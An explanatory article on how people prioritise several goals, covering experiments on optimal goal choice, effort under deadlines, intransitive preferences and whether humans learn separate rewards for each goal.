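People usually have to weigh their goals themselves. Someone with two reports due on Friday has to choose each morning which to work on, and the sensible choice depends on how far along each report is and how much time remains. Psychologists have recreated such situations in experiments and compared people's choices with the best possible ones. People's priorities change during these experiments, which resembles the way some artificial agents change their weights. It is harder to establish whether this means that people keep a separate reward for each goal.

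### Two goals and a limited number of turns

In *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals* (2016), Ballard, Yeo and colleagues gave 20 people a computer game with two scores, blue and green. On each turn, the player chose which score to favour. The favoured score had an 80% chance of making progress and the other had a 20% chance, independently of the first. The players knew these odds. Each round lasted between 11 and 24 turns.

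In half of the rounds, players had goals to reach. Both scores started below 10, and the player gained 3 pence for each one that reached 10. In the other half, players had outcomes to avoid. Both scores started higher, progress meant not losing a point, and the player lost 3 pence for each score that fell to 9 or below. The two versions are mathematically the same problem, because each score needs a certain number of successes in the remaining turns.

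Ballard and colleagues calculated the best choice in every situation by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. After the last turn, the value of a situation is the number of goals the player has met. One turn earlier, the value of each choice is the average of the values it can lead to, and the better choice gives the value of that situation. Repeating this step back to the first turn gives the whole policy. (It is the Bellman equation without discounting, with all the reward at the end.)

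Suppose blue needs one more success and green needs three. With the game's odds, the expected number of goals met is:

| Turns left | Favour blue now | Favour green now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.52 | 1.60 | Green |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.16 | Green |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.84 | Blue |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Blue |

With three or four turns left, the player should work on green, which is further behind, because blue needs only one success and the player can probably get it later. With two turns left, green can no longer be achieved, so the player should secure blue.

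Each person played 144 rounds, which varied in how hard it was to meet both goals and how far apart the scores started. After removing turns when the scores were equal or one goal was already settled, the researchers had 28,165 decisions to compare with the best policy.

When people had goals to reach, they favoured the worse-placed goal less often than they should have, with odds about 60% lower than the best policy's (a regression coefficient of −0.46). When they had outcomes to avoid, they favoured it slightly too often, with odds about 20% higher (0.09). Ballard and colleagues say people favoured it in about 45% of choices with goals to reach and 65% with outcomes to avoid. The shares implied by their regression are lower, about 28% and 45%, but the gap is similar.

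Both biases were statistically significant, although the second is small and comes from only 20 people, so it needs repeating with a larger group.

### Why the wording might matter

Ballard and colleagues had predicted both biases from prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to this theory, people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose.

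To see how this applies to the game, suppose there are two turns left, blue needs one success and green needs two. Both choices then lead to 1.096 goals on average, but they differ in risk:

| First choice | Meet both goals | Meet one | Meet neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour blue | 13% | 83% | 4% |
| Favour green | 23% | 64% | 13% |

Favouring blue, the better-placed goal, is the cautious choice. If the first goal a player reaches is worth 1 and the second only 0.8, favouring blue is worth 1.07 on average and favouring green 1.05. If the same situation is described as a threat, where the player loses 1 for the first failure and only 0.8 for the second, favouring blue loses 0.90 on average and favouring green 0.88, so the player should gamble on green. Therefore, a second gain or loss that matters less than the first is enough to produce both biases.

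The difference between winning 3 pence and 6 is too small to affect anyone's finances, so if this explanation is right, the diminishing value comes from how people perceive the outcomes, not from what the money can buy. But the experiment does not rule out other explanations. People may also misjudge their chances of meeting both goals, care more about avoiding a bad outcome than reaching a good one, or feel that time is passing at a different speed. In some earlier experiments with repeated gambles, people did the opposite and took more risk after a win, possibly because they had no specific goal.

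### Effort before a deadline

Effort adds a further conflict, because people usually avoid it unless the reward is large enough. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*, Pisauro, Pollicino and colleagues (2026) tested whether a deadline changes this. In each round, people had eight turns to fill a progress bar. On each turn they chose between an easy option with more coins and a harder one with fewer coins but more progress, then did the work. They kept the coins from the round only if they filled the bar in time.

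Pisauro and colleagues define deadline pressure as the work left divided by the time left:

P = (1 − share of the bar filled) / (turns left, including this one)

At the start of a round, P is 1/8, or 0.125. With two turns left, P is 0.25 if the bar is half full and 0.05 if it is 90% full.

The three main studies used different people and two kinds of effort:

| Study | People | Effort | Goals completed |
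|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, in a brain scanner | Squeezing a hand grip | 65.8% |
| 2 | 15, in a laboratory | Squeezing a hand grip | 70.4% |
| 3 | 40, online | Clicking a mouse | 62.1% |

(The researchers excluded four people from the second and third studies for ignoring the instructions or completing fewer than 10 of the 30 goals, so the rates for those studies may be slightly flattering.)

In all three studies, people chose the harder option more often as pressure rose. When the same people made similar choices before the main task, with no goal to reach, greater effort put them off. In the first study, greater effort made the harder option more attractive when people had a bar to fill. After filling it, they went back to avoiding effort.

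The formula that best predicted the choices gives each option the value

coins + c × P × effort

where c is a person's sensitivity to pressure. Suppose c is 40, and someone can earn 7 coins at 20% of their full strength or 4 coins at 70%. At the starting pressure of 0.125, the easy option is worth 7 + 1 = 8 and the hard one 4 + 3.5 = 7.5. At a pressure of 0.25, they are worth 9 and 11, so the person switches to the hard option.

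This formula predicted 74% of the choices in the first study. It did better than formulas that treated progress and time separately, and better than a simple rule of working hard until a certain turn and then easing off. The second-best formula assumed that people value coins less when pressure makes them less likely to keep the coins.

A fourth study suggests that people wanted the progress rather than the effort. Its 30 participants did no physical work and chose between more coins and more progress, but pressure affected them in much the same way.

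People who more often chose the hard option on the first turn tended to finish earlier, with a correlation of −0.73 in the first study and −0.42 in the third. In the first study, people also worked harder in the first half of a round than in the second, which is the opposite of the procrastination that clashing discount factors can cause. This difference did not appear in the third study.

The brain scans showed that, as pressure rose, activity fell in part of the midcingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, and in the putamen, a deeper structure that helps control movement. A neighbouring part of the midcingulate cortex responded when a turn relieved more or less pressure than the person had expected. In the anterior cingulate cortex, further forward, one area tracked the chosen effort while the bar was unfilled and another tracked it afterwards. The putamen tracked effort the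 same way in both cases.

Pisauro and colleagues think the brain may therefore register the same effort as a drawback in one system and as valuable in another. That is possible, but different areas could instead handle different steps in calculating a single value. The scans show which quantities brain activity varies with, and even a single value is calculated from several quantities.

### Choosing by ranked attributes

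Both of these accounts add things up. A much simpler method is to rank the goals, as in lexicographic ordering. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) studied a more practical version, the lexicographic semiorder, which treats small differences on the first attribute as ties.

Tversky's example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are not fully reliable. The employer picks the brighter of two candidates if their scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Suppose there are three candidates:

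| Candidate | Test score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

X beats Y on experience because their scores are only 3 points apart, and Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z beats X because their scores differ by 6. The employer's preferences are therefore circular, which violates transitivity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.

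Such preferences can be expensive. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) explain that a person who will pay a little for each preferred swap becomes a "money pump". The owner of Z would pay to exchange it for Y, then pay to exchange Y for X, then pay again to get Z back.

The thresholded rule for safety avoids these circles because it gives each option a capped score that does not depend on the alternatives. A rule with a slack, which accepts any option close enough to the best one available, can produce circles when someone applies it to one pair at a time. With a slack of 3 points, it makes the same choices as the employer.

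Tversky tested whether people make circular choices, preferring A to B and B to C but C to A, by offering students five gambles. The gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, in equal steps. Each card showed the chance of winning as a slice of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Of 18 students, Tversky selected the eight who showed signs of circular choices in a first session and had them compare every pair 20 times over five weeks.

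Six of the eight students had circular preferences. One of them chose the larger prize at least 75% of the time in every pair of neighbouring gambles, but chose the smaller prize with better odds 85% of the time when comparing the two extreme gambles. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences obeyed it.

People do not always make the same choice when they see the same pair again, which complicates the evidence. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a lecturer who always prefers the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building on each of three days. She ranks the places ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Over the week, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her choices look circular, although she has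 a consistent ranking each day.

When Regenwetter and colleagues allowed for such changes of mind, only one of Tversky's eight students clearly violated transitivity. They repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not preselected and again found one clear violation.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, found more support for circular choices when they reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four repetitions of it. The experiments had 116 participants, but no detailed data were available for the 26 whom the original researchers had screened out. For 41 people, the evidence strongly favoured a model with circular preferences over one that placed no restrictions on their choices. Tversky's semiorder was the better model for only four of these people, while a model in which people weigh every difference was better for 31. The researchers could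 not tell which model was better for the other six. Birnbaum (2010) also concluded from other tests that few people choose between gambles by a lexicographic semiorder.

Weighing differences can also produce circular preferences, if large differences count disproportionately more than small ones. Suppose one step in the odds matters half as much as one step in the prize, but four steps in the odds matter twice as much as four steps in the prize. A person would then choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better odds when comparing the two extremes, even while considering both attributes every time.

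### Do changing priorities mean separate rewards?

The formula for deadline pressure resembles a weighted sum in which the weight on progress depends on the situation. The weight rises as a person falls behind, much as an agent with bodily needs gives more weight to water as it gets thirstier. People may, like some of these agents, hold separate rewards and adjust the balance between them, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they do.

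But the best policy in Ballard's game also changes its priorities. In the example, it switches from green to blue when two turns are left, even though it maximises a single quantity, the expected number of goals met. Any agent that plans ahead for one payoff will put different things first at different times, if it knows the scores and the turns remaining. Pisauro and colleagues similarly acknowledge that deadline pressure may be a way of estimating the risk of missing long-run reward. Players lose all their coins if they miss the goal, so someone who cared only about coins would also have reason to work harder after falling behind.

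People's departures from the best policy also do not show whether they learn a separate value for each goal or only a total. A single value that gives the second goal less weight than the first reproduces both biases that Ballard and colleagues found. And if the goals add up with fixed weights, no record of choices can show whether an agent uses the repaired version of reward decomposition or learns only the total.

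Circular preferences would be better evidence. A person who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X cannot be choosing by one fixed score for each option. A researcher would need to show that the person holds all three preferences at the same time, rather than changing them between choices. Even then, the result would show that people compare options attribute by attribute, not that they have learned a separate value for each goal.

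Another approach is to change what the goals are worth and see how quickly people adapt. Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022) did this with 192 people online in *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*. Each of two actions could lead to a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither, with probabilities that drifted over time. Before every choice, an instruction set the goal. It was either to get gold (which earned a point) or to avoid black (which lost a point), and the other colour did not affect the score.

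An agent that stores one blended value for each action learns only from the points it wins or loses. If it meets a black circle while black is harmless, it learns nothing that will help when the goal changes. An agent that tracks gold and black circles separately can use that experience as soon as the goal changes. People did this too, more strongly when seeking gold than when avoiding black, but they also relied partly on a blended value.

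They also had trouble letting go of the goal of avoiding black. Even when black was harmless, they tended to avoid actions that had recently led to it, as if avoiding punishment still carried some weight despite the instruction. Sharp and colleagues interpret the habit more cautiously, as a way to save the mental effort of switching goals.

This is good evidence that people keep separate predictions about what their actions lead to, but weaker evidence that they keep separate rewards, because someone could predict both circles and then score them with whatever single reward applies at the moment. The same doubt applies to *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (2025), which discusses findings that people solve new tasks by reusing solutions to earlier ones. The algorithm that predicts this behaviour stores several policies and evaluates them by separate features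 of their results.

Recordings from single neurons could provide more direct evidence. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals learn a separate value for each type of reward, such as food and water, and weight these values by their current needs. If so, individual dopamine neurons should signal prediction errors more strongly for some types of reward than for others. The experiments on dopamine and time horizons could not test this because each used only one type of reward. A suitable experiment would offer an animal both food and water, and check whether each neuron still signalled errors most strongly for the same reward as the animal went from hungry to thirsty.

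A test with a long sequence of moves and little time to think might show more clearly than coloured circles whether people store a separate value for each goal or only a combined one. Participants would learn the sequence with two goals at fixed weights, and the experimenter would then change the weights. Participants who had stored separate values could reweight them immediately. Those who had stored only the combined value would have to plan the whole sequence again, so they should be slower or make more mistakes.
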